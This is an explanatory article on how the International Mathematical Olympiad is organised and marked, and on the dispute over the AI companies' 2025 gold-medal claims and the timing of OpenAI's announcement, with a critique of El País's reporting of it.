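# AI companies' gold-medal claims at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and El País's reconstruction of the dispute

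## How does the International Mathematical Olympiad work?

In July 2025, the AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six problems from that month's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a score that earns a student a gold medal. Some of the mathematicians who mark the contest objected to the timing of the announcements and to the suggestion that anyone had officially graded an AI's work. Fernández de Lis (2026) reconstructed the dispute for the Spanish newspaper El País in *Cómo los gigantes de la IA intentaron tomar al asalto*.

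The IMO is a yearly mathematics contest for school students, first held in 1959. The 2025 contest, on Australia's Sunshine Coast, drew 630 contestants from 110 countries. Much of the argument about AI is about how the IMO marks scripts and the score it requires for gold.

### The exam

Under the IMO's *General Regulations*, each country sends a team of up to six students. They sit two papers on consecutive mornings (15 and 16 July in 2025). Each paper lasts four and a half hours and has three problems worth seven points each, so a perfect score is 42. Students may use only writing and drawing instruments such as rulers and compasses. Calculators, books and protractors are not allowed. Students work alone and write proofs in their own language. A correct answer without a supporting argument earns few points.

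Only these contestants can win medals. Deputy team leaders could also ask to sit the 2026 paper, but under that year's rules they would not count as participants. So when a company says a model reached "gold-medal level", the phrase can only mean that the model scored at or above the gold cutoff for the contest it attempted.

### Choosing the problems

Every participating country except the host can propose up to six new problems. A committee in the host country cuts the proposals down to a shortlist. Each country's team leader arrives a few days before the students and only then sees the shortlist. The leaders and a chair form the Jury, which picks the six problems by majority vote and approves the translations. Leaders may not contact their students until the second paper is over, and everyone must keep the unused shortlisted problems secret until the end of the following year's IMO.

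Problems 1 to 6 in 2025 came from the USA, Vietnam, Colombia, Lithuania, Italy and Singapore, respectively, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). Keeping the problems secret before the contest prevents students from gaining an unfair advantage over one another. It also makes a new IMO paper attractive as a test of AI, since the problems should not be in any model's training data.

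### Coordination

The IMO's name for marking is coordination, and the markers are coordinators. It goes like this:

1. Before the exam, the coordinators for each problem draft a marking scheme, a confidential rubric that fixes what partial progress is worth. The Jury approves it.
2. After the exam, the team's leader and deputy read their own students' scripts. Coordinators read the same scripts independently.
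3. Two coordinators meet the leader and deputy and go through the scripts with them.
4. The two sides agree on a whole number from 0 to 7 for each student and sign a form.
5. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the problem captain (the senior coordinator for that problem), then to the Chief Coordinator, and finally to the Jury.

For students from the host country, the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem take the coordinators' place.

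Evan Chen, a coach of the US team who blogs as vEnhance, coordinated Problem 3 in 2025. vEnhance's *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) describes what the job involves. In Problem 3, a function f from positive integers to positive integers is "bonza" if f(a) divides $b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$ for all positive integers a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every bonza function f and every positive integer n.

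Coordinators start by trying the problem themselves. Chen got up at 5 a.m. to try his and had written a full solution by 6. He usually feels lucky to solve a problem of this rank within the four and a half hours allowed, so he concluded that the Jury had misjudged the difficulty and that the medal cutoffs would be high.

The next job is the marking scheme, which the coordinators have to write before they have seen a single script. Most correct solutions to Problem 3 pass through the same milestones. The research group Epoch AI outlines Chen's reference solution in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025):

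- Show that f(n) always divides $n^n$. (Set a and b both equal to n in the definition and this drops out.)
- Show that either f(n) = n for all n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.
- In the second case, show that f(n) is always a power of 2.
- Deduce that f(n) ≤ 4n.
- Construct a bonza function that actually reaches 4n for some n, which makes the answer c = 4.

A student can fall short of any of these in ways nobody foresaw. Chen lists some that he wishes the scheme had covered. One was a construction that worked except for the value f(2) = 8, which is impossible because f(2) must divide 2², or 4. Another was a proof that f(p) = 1 for large primes p, assuming f(n) = 1 for some n > 1. The coordinators had spent much of their preparation time arguing about a deduction that, as far as Chen could tell, no student made.

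Chen then read about 100 scripts at his table, in languages including Bulgarian, Persian, Mongolian and Vietnamese, though he found handwriting a bigger obstacle than language. Small words mattered because claims about *some* prime, all sufficiently large primes and all odd primes mean different things.

The meetings were mostly straightforward. Chen mentions a standing joke that leaders act as defence lawyers and coordinators as prosecutors, but says the reality is much friendlier. The 2025 marking scheme for Problem 3 was harsh, though, and several times he had to fetch the problem captain to tell a leader that "yes, it's really this strict".

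Monash University's *Monash mathematicians lead the world at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad* describes dozens of mathematicians grading many thousands of pages, in more than 50 languages, in under three days. It quotes Daniel Mathews, deputy chair of the problem committee, as saying, "Every single mark is a negotiation." Coordinators are unpaid. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a 2025 marker from Australia describes volunteering for both the problem setting and the grading.

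An official IMO score therefore depends on an approved marking scheme, two independent readings and a signature from each side, not just one expert's opinion of the proof. Any competent marker should give a complete and correct proof seven points, even without the scheme. But if a proof has a gap, an outsider who hasn't seen the scheme can only guess at the mark.

### Medals and the 2025 results

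The IMO has no fixed pass mark for gold. Under its regulations, at most half the contestants should get a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve gets gold. The Jury chooses cutoffs that come close to these proportions, and it needs a two-thirds majority to give medals to more than half the contestants.

Leaders have an interest in where the medal boundaries fall, so since 2015 the Jury has debated and voted on charts that show how many medals of each colour an option would produce, but not the scores behind them (Myers, 2026, *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*). In 2025 half the field was 315 students. Because many students tie, the nearest available totals were 302 and 321 medals, and the Jury chose 321.

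| Medal | Cutoff (of 42) | Students | Share of the 630 | Share the ratio aims at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 35 | 72 | 11.4% | 8.3% |
| Silver | 28 | 104 | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| Bronze | 19 | 145 | 23.0% | 25.0% |

The official table in the IMO's *Results* lists 72 gold medals, and Myers uses the same number. Much of the press coverage wrongly gave 67, including Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) and a Reuters story on the news site GDN Online.

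In the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for the United Kingdom, three students with 35 points share 27th place. That means 26 students scored higher, so 46 of the 72 gold medalists scored exactly 35. (Chen's blog gives 45.) The tie explains why there were more golds than the roughly 53 the ratio calls for. Raising the cutoff by one point would have left only 26 golds.

The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for Canada lists a student in 12th place with 36 points, which means that 15 students had exactly 36 and that 61 of the 72 gold medallists finished within one point of the cutoff. The Canadian student solved five problems perfectly and earned one point on Problem 6. Anyone with 35 would have received silver if they had lost one mark in coordination.

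Problem 6 largely determined the ranking among the top scorers. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that each row and column has exactly one bare square. According to Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, six students earned full marks on it and 55 earned partial marks, which leaves 569 with zero. Courthouse News (2025) reports that five students had perfect scores overall, so one of the six who solved Problem 6 must have lost marks on another problem.

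The other five problems were unusually easy by IMO standards. A typical IMO has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Chen rates olympiad problems on his own difficulty scale, and Epoch AI used his ratings to assess the 2025 exam. Problems 1 to 5 were rated between 5 and 25, and Problem 6 was rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or below.

This is why the gold cutoff was exactly five full solutions, or 35 points, the highest since 2005. The cutoff was 29 in 2024 and 24 in 2021. A student who solved everything in 2025 except Problems 3 and 6 got 28 points and a silver medal. A gold medal depends on how a score ranks among the students who sat that year's paper, so the level of mathematics it represents can change from year to year.

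### Natural-language and formal proofs

IMO students write their proofs in natural language, using ordinary mathematical prose with symbols. Mathematicians have well-developed standards for what counts as a valid proof, but software can't reliably check natural-language proofs, as Epoch AI points out, so a person has to read them.

A formal proof is computer code written for a program called a proof assistant, which checks every step against the rules of logic. The best-known proof assistant in this story is Lean. If the code passes, the proof is correct and there is no need to debate its marks.

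But someone first has to write the problem itself in Lean, and a mistake there changes the problem. In the bonza condition, for example, the quantity $b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$ can be negative, but Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives zero instead. Every positive integer divides zero, so a careless translation would allow functions that the real problem rules out. There is also far less mathematics in Lean than in prose, which for a long time made it hard to train AI on formal proofs.

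### The 2024 result

At the 2024 IMO in Bath, England, Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 used formal proofs and together scored 28 points, one below the gold cutoff of 29. Only the 58 student gold medallists scored higher.

Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) explains how the systems worked. Because Lean material was scarce, DeepMind used its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from prose into Lean. AlphaProof then practised on them by generating candidate answers, searching for Lean steps that would prove or disprove each one, and gradually learning which kinds of step work. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, combined a language model with an engine that deduces properties of a figure.

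AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including one that only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Chen was a coordinator for one of these, about a snail called Turbo crossing a grid full of hidden monsters. Two former gold medallists, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions by the criteria used for students. Gowers holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Myers also analysed the medal cutoffs. The four full solutions earned seven points each, for a total of 28.

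That seems a sound mark for the proofs, but the systems did not work under exam conditions, as DeepMind said at the time. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company explained that people had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and that the systems needed minutes for one problem and up to three days for the others. Students get nine hours for all six. Gowers wrote that students would undoubtedly have scored higher with that much time per problem, though he also expected computing times to fall. The AlphaProof paper, later published in *Nature*, also mentions "several days of computation", according to SMC España's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad*.

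In July 2026, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned full marks on that year's IMO problems, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). DeepMind has also kept working with machine-checked proofs. Its AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open problems from a set of 353 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to SMC España's *Diseñan AlphaProof Nexus, una nueva herramienta de IA para abordar demostraciones matemáticas* (2026). For the 2025 IMO, though, neither OpenAI nor DeepMind used Lean. Their models wrote proofs in prose, so people had to mark them.

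## What did El País report, and on what evidence?

Fernández de Lis's article for El País centres on a conflict between the companies' needs and the students'. In July 2025, the people best placed to mark the companies' proofs were volunteers who had just worked through the students' scripts. Fernández de Lis is the paper's correspondent for science, health and technology. She previously edited those sections and, before that, founded the science section of Público, another Spanish daily.

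The Spanish original is dated either 21 or 22 March. The mathematics bulletin of UNAM, Mexico's national university, reprinted the text in two parts in April and May 2026 and dates the original to 21 March. The original's web address contains the date 22 March. CATEDU's *Influencia de la IA en el desarrollo de las matemáticas* (2026), a Spanish text for teachers, included that link by the next morning. Time zones may explain the difference. Madrid was seven hours ahead of Mexico City that week, so an article posted in Madrid in the early hours of the 22nd would have reached Mexican readers on the 21st. El País published an English version on 28 March.

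### The story as she tells it

Fernández de Lis opens by reporting that an AI had won its first IMO medal, then tells the reader that this is a lie. She spent four months talking to about a dozen people about what happened on the Sunshine Coast between 10 and 20 July. She warns that their accounts contradict one another. She considers it clear, however, that those involved would have preferred headlines about the students, such as Ivan Chasovskikh, who competed under a neutral flag and got a perfect score.

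She then describes the unpaid work behind the contest. For 2025, countries proposed 250 problems. The markers studied them in their spare time, fixed the "ugly" ones and kept about 30. About ten days before the students arrived, some two dozen people began meeting for 10 to 12 hours a day to settle the final paper. Flights and hotels cost around three million euros, which companies and sometimes governments pay.

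She writes that AI companies had been coming to the IMO for several years to train their models on the problems and meet students they might later hire. In 2025 they also wanted medals. The IMO invited six of them to send people to Australia: Google, OpenAI, Huawei, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), and two smaller groups that work on AI for mathematics, Harmonic and Numina. There was a panel discussion and some talks. Gregor Dolinar, president of the IMO Board, concedes that the decision to invite them came rather late.

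On 17 July, the day after the second paper, Dolinar emailed the markers to ask who had time to grade the companies' solutions too. He saw this as adding six students to the existing 600. Many of the markers had barely slept, and they took it as a request to work for corporations unpaid. They refused and sent a list of objections. The organisers then asked the companies to hold their results for a week.

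OpenAI posted its result on X on the night of the closing ceremony. Fernández de Lis writes that the company claimed a gold-medal-level performance, which journalists turned into a medal, and that nobody corrected them. That same night, Google's staff, who had been waiting, went looking for markers to validate their own solutions.

The last part of the article covers the aftermath. Dolinar defends the publicity as good for the IMO. The Chinese company DeepSeek later announced its own "gold" without involving the organisers. The mathematician Terence Tao suggests a separate contest for AI, just as sprinters and racing drivers compete separately. The article ends with an elegiac description of a world of pencil, paper and stopwatch that may be close to its end.

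Her sympathy for the contestants is plain throughout. The title translates roughly as "How the AI giants tried to storm the last redoubt of the human mind: the mathematical olympiads". She describes the companies as trillion-dollar corporations with "ultra-secret" algorithms and the contestants as *chavales*, or kids, whose coach calls them "chicks". She describes the oath in which students promise to respect the rules, then remarks that some multinationals were not going to respect the same ones. This assumes that the companies had rules to respect, but according to *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, a marker's forum post about the event, there were no formal agreements or regulations on AI participation.

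### Who speaks

Nine of the roughly dozen people have names in the article:

- Gregor Dolinar, the IMO president
- Elisa Lorenzo, a marker and former Spanish contestant
- María Gaspar, who has led the Spanish team since 1984
- Arnaud Maret, the Swiss marker responsible for Problem 5
- Thang Luong, the scientist who led Google DeepMind's work with the IMO
- Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who won IMO gold at 13 and was in Australia for the 2025 contest
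- Miguel, Fernando and Diego, three members of the Spanish team, aged 17 to 19

OpenAI did not answer the paper's questions. El País did not quote the other four invited companies or any contestant outside Spain, including Chasovskikh.

So five of the nine are Gaspar, the three students she coached, and Lorenzo, her former pupil. A Spanish newspaper would naturally start with them, and they give the article most of its warmth, but as a result readers see the closing night largely from a Spanish perspective.

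The markers' complaint was not limited to the Spanish team. Maret has no connection to the team, and *IMO 2025*, the Australian marker's blog post, raised much the same objections on 22 July 2025, eight months before the El País article. The post says that AI took coverage that would probably have gone to the students, and that "officially graded" was a misrepresentation at best.

The narrow sample matters more for the students, because Fernández de Lis quotes only one of the 630 on the announcements. She also writes that "the markers" refused Dolinar's request, without saying how many signed the reply or whether anyone disagreed. Some evidently helped eventually, since Google DeepMind (2025) announced that IMO coordinators had graded and certified its results.

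### Who called it a "shame"?

None of the students calls the announcements shameful in the Spanish version, though a reader of the English version could easily think they did.

Lorenzo, the marker, recalls reacting to OpenAI's post with "Pero qué cabrones, qué vergüenza", roughly "What bastards, how shameful". The English version's "how shameful" is accurate, since *vergüenza* means shame in the sense of disgrace.

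Miguel's comment is much milder. He found it "un poco feo" that they had tried to take the limelight from the students. *Feo* literally means "ugly", but applied to behaviour it means something like "not very nice". The English version translates the phrase as "a bit unfair", which sounds slightly more like a complaint about rules.

When Diego calls something a shame ("es una pena", or "it's a pity"), he is talking about university admissions. It bothers him that someone can train hard for the olympiad and still miss a place to study mathematics because of an 8 out of 10 in another subject. He and his teammates want universities to make special arrangements for olympiad contestants, as they do for athletes.

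Maret remembers a Google employee telling him that every hour between OpenAI's press release and Google's was a *vergüenza* for Google. The word is used again here, but "embarrassment" is probably the better translation this time.

Lorenzo, an adult marker, is the article's source for the view that the announcements were a shame. Fernández de Lis also writes, in her own summary, that everyone in the story feels some *pena* (sorrow) that the companies' quarrels are what people remember of the 2025 IMO, but no student says this in the article.

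The English version makes a more serious error with *corregir*, which means both "to correct" and "to mark". It calls the *correctores*, or markers, "proofreaders", and it has Google's staff showing Maret their solution and asking him to "fix it". In Spanish they ask "¿Puedes corregirlo?", which in this setting means "Can you mark it?" If Google had asked an IMO marker to repair its proof, the result would no longer have been the model's own work, but nobody in the article accuses Google of that.

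### How strong is the evidence?

The main claims have quite different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support in the article |
|---|---|
| Dolinar asked the markers to grade AI solutions | Lorenzo and Dolinar both describe the email |
| The markers refused and set out their objections | Lorenzo's account, with quotations from their letter |
| The companies agreed to wait a week | Dolinar |
| OpenAI never answered the request to wait | Fernández de Lis, with no source |
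| Google staff asked a marker to grade a proof during the evening | Maret; Luong does not deny it |
| An AI solution to Problem 5 deserved zero points | One unnamed marker |
| Comparable AI runs can cost over $1 million in energy | "Some sources" |

El País's account of the emails is the best supported part of its report. Lorenzo and Dolinar, who were on opposite sides of the argument, agree on what he asked for and differ only on how reasonable it was. Readers can see the text of the markers' reply for themselves.

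El País's statement that OpenAI did not respond is less well sourced than it appears. Dolinar is quoted as saying that all the companies accepted. In the next sentence, Fernández de Lis corrects this to almost all, because OpenAI did not respond. She may have learned this from Dolinar elsewhere in the interview or from someone else, but she does not say.

Maret's story has good support. He was having a drink when three men in Google DeepMind jackets found him and opened a laptop. The marker's account in *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* also describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking for verdicts on the spot, but does not name the company. Luong says members of the IMO's advisory board, including the president, directed and facilitated all of Google's contacts, which is compatible with what Maret saw. "Harassment" is a stronger word,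 and Fernández de Lis attributes it only to "some" markers. Maret himself seems more amused than harassed, wondering when he will next have the bargaining power to say no to Google.

The remark about Problem 5 deserves the most caution. An unnamed marker says that the AI could guess the final answer but "could not prove any part correctly", and that a student who handed this in would have got zero and a referral to the Ethics Committee. Fernández de Lis does not say which company's AI this was. It can't have been the solution Google was graded on, because Google's score of 35 required full marks on Problem 5. OpenAI and Google have both published their proofs, so anyone can check them. One commenter under the same forum post read both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and judged each proof valid. The marker was most likely looking at work from a company other than OpenAI or Google.

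In the El País article, Fernández de Lis disputes the medals and the way the companies behaved. Her only evidence against the mathematics is an anonymous comment on Problem 5. CATEDU nevertheless tells teachers that the article refutes the companies' claims about their IMO solutions.

The evidence for the energy figure is even weaker. The figure comes from unnamed sources and refers to "similar" tests rather than the 2025 runs. Near the start of the article, Fernández de Lis writes that nobody knows how much time, energy or computing power the companies used.

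She does not list the contradictions she warns about, but a few are visible. Dolinar says that the decision to invite companies came late, while Luong says that Google's participation had been planned for several months. Both may be right if Google was preparing long before the IMO decided on a wider invitation. Her claim that those involved wanted different headlines also does not fit Dolinar well, because he thinks the AI coverage introduced the IMO to many people who had never heard of it.

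### Details that don't check out

The background passages contain several small errors that are easy to check. Fernández de Lis writes that Chasovskikh earned his perfect score in four and a half hours, but that is the length of one paper, and he sat two. She also writes that the organisers choose the six problems, but the Jury does. At one point she says the contestants come from "hundreds of countries", although elsewhere she gives the figure as about 100. The contest has also not been held every year since 1959. According to the UK IMO Register, a database of British contestants, the 1980 IMO in Mongolia never took place, and Britain sent teams to unofficial replacements in Finland and Luxembourg.

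El País's claim that markers reward "elegance and simplicity" is more misleading. The marking schemes that vEnhance describes reward progress towards a proof instead. This matters for the AI solutions because some readers found OpenAI's prose very odd, and odd prose loses no marks if the argument is sound.

The most surprising claim is that Google co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis won IMO medals. It appears in the Spanish text, so it is not a translation error.

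Hassabis was born in 1976 and grew up in London, so he would have competed for the United Kingdom by the mid-1990s at the latest. The UK IMO Register records every British team since 1967, and he is not on any of them or among the reserves it lists.

Brin was born in 1973, grew up in the United States and started university in the autumn of 1990, so his last two chances to compete were the IMOs of 1989 and 1990. The IMO's records don't list him on the US team in either year. He could only have won a medal in 1988 or earlier, when he was 14 or younger. That is possible, as Tao's medal shows, but it would be a well-known part of Brin's biography. The claim is almost certainly wrong for Brin and plainly wrong for Hassabis.

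Fernández de Lis cited the two men to show that IMO medallists go on to run technology companies. She could have used a real example from Google, Noam Shazeer. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) lists him in the 1994 US team, whose six members all scored a perfect 42. As a Google engineer, he later co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

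## Did OpenAI break an embargo?

According to El País, the IMO asked AI companies to hold their results for a week, but OpenAI never replied and published on the night of the closing ceremony. On 20 July 2025, a user of the proof assistant Lean wrote of OpenAI "violating the news embargo" in Asher's forum thread *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025).

An embargo can be an agreement not to publish before a set date, or only a request. A company that publishes early has broken its word if it agreed to wait, but not if it never heard of the request, though it may still have behaved badly. OpenAI almost certainly never promised to wait a week. El País and OpenAI disagree about whether anyone asked the company to, and nobody seems to have published the message that would settle this.

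### The order of events

- Around May 2025: The IMO emails OpenAI about taking part in a Lean version of the contest, and OpenAI declines. This is the account of Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, in posts on X that Willison quotes.
- 15 and 16 July: The students sit the two papers.
- 16 July: IMO officials meet the cooperating companies, which agree to announce nothing before 28 July. The source is Mikhail Samin, who runs a nonprofit called the AI Governance and Safety Institute and was passing on what others had told him.
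- 17 July: Dolinar asks the markers to grade the companies' solutions, and they refuse.
- 19 July: The students receive their medals. Alexander Wei, another OpenAI researcher, announces his company's result on X at about 6 p.m. in Queensland, or 1 a.m. in California.
- 21 July: Google DeepMind announces its result.
- By 23 July: ByteDance announces a silver-level score.
- 28 July: Harmonic announces a gold-level score, with proofs in Lean.

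### Before or after the closing ceremony?

Samin's first account was harsher than El País's. He wrote on X that OpenAI had announced its result before the closing ceremony, while the students were still waiting for their medals. People who were there, or who dealt with the IMO directly, said the announcement came later.

Every post on X has an ID number that encodes when it was posted. Jiang's forum thread *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025) links to Wei's post, and the ID in that link corresponds to 5:50 p.m. in Queensland. A programme for former contestants, the *2025 International Mathematical Olympiad Alumni Reunion*, lists approximate start times of 4 p.m. for the closing ceremony and 6 p.m. for the closing party.

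If the day ran to schedule, Wei posted at 5:50, 110 minutes after the ceremony began and ten minutes before the party. That fits the Australian marker's blog post, *IMO 2025*, which says an AI company made its announcement within an hour of the students receiving their medals. It also fits Brown's statement that OpenAI waited until the ceremony had ended, although the programme alone doesn't show whether the last speech was over by then.

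Samin's version may have started as a misreading. He had posted a screenshot of a comment by Joseph Myers, who was a coordinator in 2025 and had marked DeepMind's solutions the year before. Myers complained that OpenAI had published before the closing *party*.

### What did the IMO ask for?

Myers wrote that comment at 9:24 p.m. Queensland time the same evening, in Jiang's earlier thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025). At the party he had talked about OpenAI's post with Ria van Huffel, the IMO's Secretary General. She was happy for him to pass on the general sense of the Jury and the coordinators that it is "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce results so close to the IMO. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony.

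Myers said he couldn't speak for the IMO or its Board, and he had not had a chance to discuss the matter with Dolinar.

Mashable's *OpenAI claims gold medal performance at prestigious math competition, drama ensues* (2025) called the criticism hearsay, because Mashable had only Samin's screenshot and Myers had not confirmed that it was real. However, the forum's archive has the same words under Myers's name. They are a judgement about manners. Myers did not accuse OpenAI of breaking an agreement, and he added that he didn't think OpenAI was one of the companies that had agreed to cooperate with the IMO.

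The 28 July date is better supported than most of what Samin relayed, because the Reuters story on GDN Online also reports that IMO judges asked the cooperating companies to publish on that day. A week after the ceremony was Saturday 26 July, so the 28th was the next working day.

The accounts differ on when the IMO made the request. Samin dates the agreement to the meetings on 16 July. El País places the request after the markers turned down Dolinar's email of 17 July. The companies may have heard the request twice, or one account may have the order wrong.

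The people involved also describe the request itself in different ways:

| Who | What the IMO wanted | Whom it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Dolinar, in El País | A week's wait | The companies, all of which agreed |
| Fernández de Lis | A week's wait | The companies, but OpenAI did not answer |
| Reuters, on GDN Online | Publication on 28 July | The companies that cooperated with the IMO |
| Samin | Publication on 28 July or later | The companies at the meetings of 16 July |
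| Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive | A wait until experts had verified the results and the students had had their acclaim | "All AI labs" |
| Brown | A wait until the award ceremony was over | OpenAI |

Hassabis and Brown work for rival companies, and each described the request in a way that his own company had satisfied.

### Did OpenAI promise to wait a week?

The only evidence that OpenAI broke an embargo is Dolinar's remark that all the companies agreed to one, which El País itself corrected. Myers did not think OpenAI had cooperated with the IMO, and Reuters describes only the cooperating companies as having to wait until a set date. OpenAI told Mashable that it was not bound by any agreement because it had used its own graders instead of working with the IMO.

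As far as anyone has shown, the companies that cooperated had no contract to break either. Samin describes an understanding reached in a meeting.

OpenAI did make one smaller commitment. Brown says that before publishing, the company spoke to a member of the IMO Board, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it "happily honored" the request. In Reuters's slightly different account, OpenAI had the board member's *permission* to publish after the ceremony. Permission sounds more like an endorsement than a request does, and only OpenAI's side has described the conversation. In either version, OpenAI seems to have kept its commitment by publishing after the ceremony, though only minutes after.

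### Did it know about the week?

Brown denies it: "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that." He also said he was the only person at OpenAI who had spoken to anyone at the IMO. Fernández de Lis said OpenAI did not respond, which implies that the IMO sent it a message. Both accounts could be true if the IMO wrote to somebody else at the company, or if nobody read the message.

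Hassabis's phrase "all AI labs" also suggests that the IMO asked every lab, but he could know firsthand only what it had asked Google.

Brown gets some support from a person involved in the arrangements, whom OpenAI's critic Samin quoted. This person thought that OpenAI had effectively chosen, by default or otherwise, not to cooperate "and so not to be aware" of any ground rules the others had accepted. The same person expected that the IMO would have included OpenAI in the meeting if the company had got in touch beforehand. These remarks are critical of OpenAI for staying away, but they also imply that it probably didn't know about the date.

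OpenAI could not easily have learned of the delay from the IMO's public statements either. In their closing-day statement, which a member of the Lean forum copied into Jiang's earlier thread, the organisers said that some invited companies had privately tested their models on the problems and that the results would be "of great interest" to mathematicians and the wider public. The passage contains no date or request to wait.

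The request that Brown attributes to a board member is hard to explain. OpenAI can't have had results to publish before the exams, so the conversation about publishing them most likely took place between 16 and 19 July. If the IMO had already settled on 28 July at the meetings on the 16th, a board member would probably have known, and it is unclear why they would have asked OpenAI to wait only until the end of the ceremony.

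El País may have the order right, and the request to wait a week may have come after this conversation. The board member may also have thought that the date applied only to companies whose work the IMO was helping to mark. Or Brown's summary may leave out part of what the board member said. It is hard to choose between these explanations because neither Brown nor Reuters names the board member.

Brown's denial is more likely true than not. He made it publicly within two days of the announcement, and a single forwarded email could have disproved it. Dolinar spoke to Reuters on 21 July, and none of his quotes in its report contradict the denial. The lack of a contradiction is weak evidence, though, because an organisation run largely by volunteers, many of them on long flights home, may not have wanted a public fight.

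### Should it have asked?

In its defence, OpenAI says the IMO never offered it a suitable way to take part. Brown says the email in May was about a formal contest in Lean, which OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language. He says nobody approached the company about a natural-language option.

Myers's 30 July post in Meiburg's forum thread *Harmonic* (2025) makes this more believable. He recalled that the Chief Coordinator was still asking him about Lean versions of the problems at the start of the IMO. It became clear only a few days later that all the participating AI teams wanted the problems in English. So the IMO may not have had a natural-language event to offer when OpenAI turned down the Lean event in May. Apparently nobody went back to OpenAI when the plan changed.

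However, OpenAI could have proposed an independent assessment of prose solutions itself. According to Luong, Google, whose proofs were in ordinary language, had been planning to take part for months. On 28 June, more than two weeks before the exams, Myers wrote in Jiang's earlier thread that developers who wanted such an assessment should have been talking to the organisers "some time ago".

OpenAI would not necessarily have got an answer. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who won an IMO gold medal as a student, reported in the same thread that he had emailed the organisers well in advance to suggest an official Lean translation of the problems and got no reply. Still, OpenAI had a better chance than Buzzard, because the IMO had written to it first.

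OpenAI did consult a board member about the announcement date, which is a separate matter from asking about a place in the event. It acted on the answer, and most companies would consider that sufficient. There was also a loose precedent. Oliver Nash, who was at DeepMind for the 2024 IMO, recalled in Jiang's thread on the OpenAI claim that the DeepMind team had promised to share nothing until the competition was over. OpenAI met roughly the same standard in 2025.

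But Nash also said the reason for the promise was that the IMO is "a kids event" and the students should have time to celebrate before companies advertise. Brown similarly said OpenAI waited until after the ceremony to avoid taking the spotlight from the students. That aim is hard to reconcile with an announcement less than an hour after they got their medals. Anyone who took it seriously would have waited at least overnight, whatever the board member had said.

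Myers also had a practical objection. In June he had warned that companies in a hurry might publish while many of the people best able to comment were busy at the IMO or travelling home from Australia. That happened with OpenAI's proofs, and journalists who wanted an independent view of them that weekend were seeking it from people who were flying home.

Some of the anger had other causes. Myers saw the announcement as typical of AI companies that take whatever they can get. He also cited an incident from the same week, in which web crawlers collecting AI training data had apparently overloaded the system the coordinators used to enter scores, and the organisers had to take down the public live scoreboard. He did not connect the crawlers to OpenAI. In Asher's thread on 20 July, Buzzard called it "quite distasteful" that OpenAI had been so quick when everyone else was waiting.

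The criticism of OpenAI is therefore stronger as a complaint about courtesy than as a charge of breaking an embargo. OpenAI asked one official for the minimum and did no more than that. If it had waited a week, it would have lost little except the chance to be first.

### Why did Google publish a week early?

If the embargo date was 28 July, Google also announced before it. Google's announcement was online by 2:51 a.m. on 22 July in Queensland, when it was still Monday the 21st in California and Europe. That was less than two and a half days after OpenAI's announcement.

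Hassabis wrote on X that Google had not announced on the Friday because it respected the "IMO Board's original request", and added, "We've now been given permission to share our results". Luong told Axios that, out of respect for the students, Google had waited for the IMO to certify its score instead of publishing over the weekend.

Hassabis did not say who gave the permission. The best answer comes from Dolinar, who told Reuters that the competition had allowed the cooperating companies to publish on Monday. He knew that Google's announcement was coming, because Google DeepMind included a statement from him in it and thanked him for his "support and endorsement". It is unclear whether the rest of the Board had a say. On the Saturday night, Myers had doubted that its members could easily meet in the next few days, since they would be travelling. Dolinar may have decided alone or consulted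 them by email.

Reuters did not report any reason from Dolinar for the change. The most likely reason is that OpenAI's post had left little point in waiting. The students had already lost the headlines to an AI story, and the only companies still keeping quiet were the ones that had done what the IMO asked. Arnaud Maret recalled a Google employee who found every hour of delay embarrassing, which suggests that Google was pressing for an answer.

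Another explanation that circulated that weekend was that Google had its result on Friday but announced it after OpenAI because its marketing department took until Monday to approve a post. Willison mentioned this rumour, then corrected it after reading Hassabis's statement. It is also hard to reconcile with the closing party on Saturday evening, where Google's staff were still looking for someone to mark their proofs.

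Hassabis's comparison with Friday is a little too favorable to Google, because Friday was the day before the closing ceremony and OpenAI didn't publish then either. His version of the request also leaves out the date, which hides the fact that Google waited only two of the nine days requested. The real difference between the companies is that Google asked the IMO and got its consent. For the students, the difference was two more days. The Australian marker complained in *IMO 2025* that competing companies had "rushed to announce" once OpenAI had done so.

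Harmonic kept to the original date and presented its result in a live broadcast on 28 July, although Dolinar's permission covered all the cooperating companies and it could have published on the 21st along with Google. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) announces the score and a new iPhone app but does not mention the delay. In Meiburg's thread, between questions about how Harmonic had translated the problems into Lean, Myers thanked the company for waiting "a reasonable time after the IMO".

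## Were any of the AI scores official?

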